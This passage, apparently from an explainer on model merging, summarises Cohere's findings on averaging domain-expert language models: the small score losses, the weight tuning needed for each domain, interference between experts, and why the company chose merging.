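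Merging lowered scores by an average of only 1.8% relative to the experts, with the largest drop in code. More complicated merging methods were not significantly better. After merging, a little further training at a low learning rate raised many scores to the experts' level or above.

The weights in the average have to add up to one, so giving more weight to one expert takes it from others. Cohere found that this usually improved scores in the favoured expert's domain, but that the resulting losses in other domains were "much less predictable". The surprises were rarely large, since even big changes in the weights typically moved scores by 2–3%. Still, the developers had to find good weights by trial and error, using tests in every domain. They couldn't do this for an unseen domain, because they would have no test scores from it.

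Most of the merged model's scores are also for domains in which an expert had trained, and the report doesn't compare the model with one trained on all the data together. Cohere merged the experts largely for practical reasons. Merging let separate teams work in parallel, each with its own data and training methods, and rebalance the model afterwards without retraining it.

Some experts made others worse when merged, and even small differences in style or formatting could cause this. Cohere addressed the problem by including a little data from other domains in each expert's training, much as Ding and colleagues did with CLIP. Cohere concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than getting the best possible performance from each.
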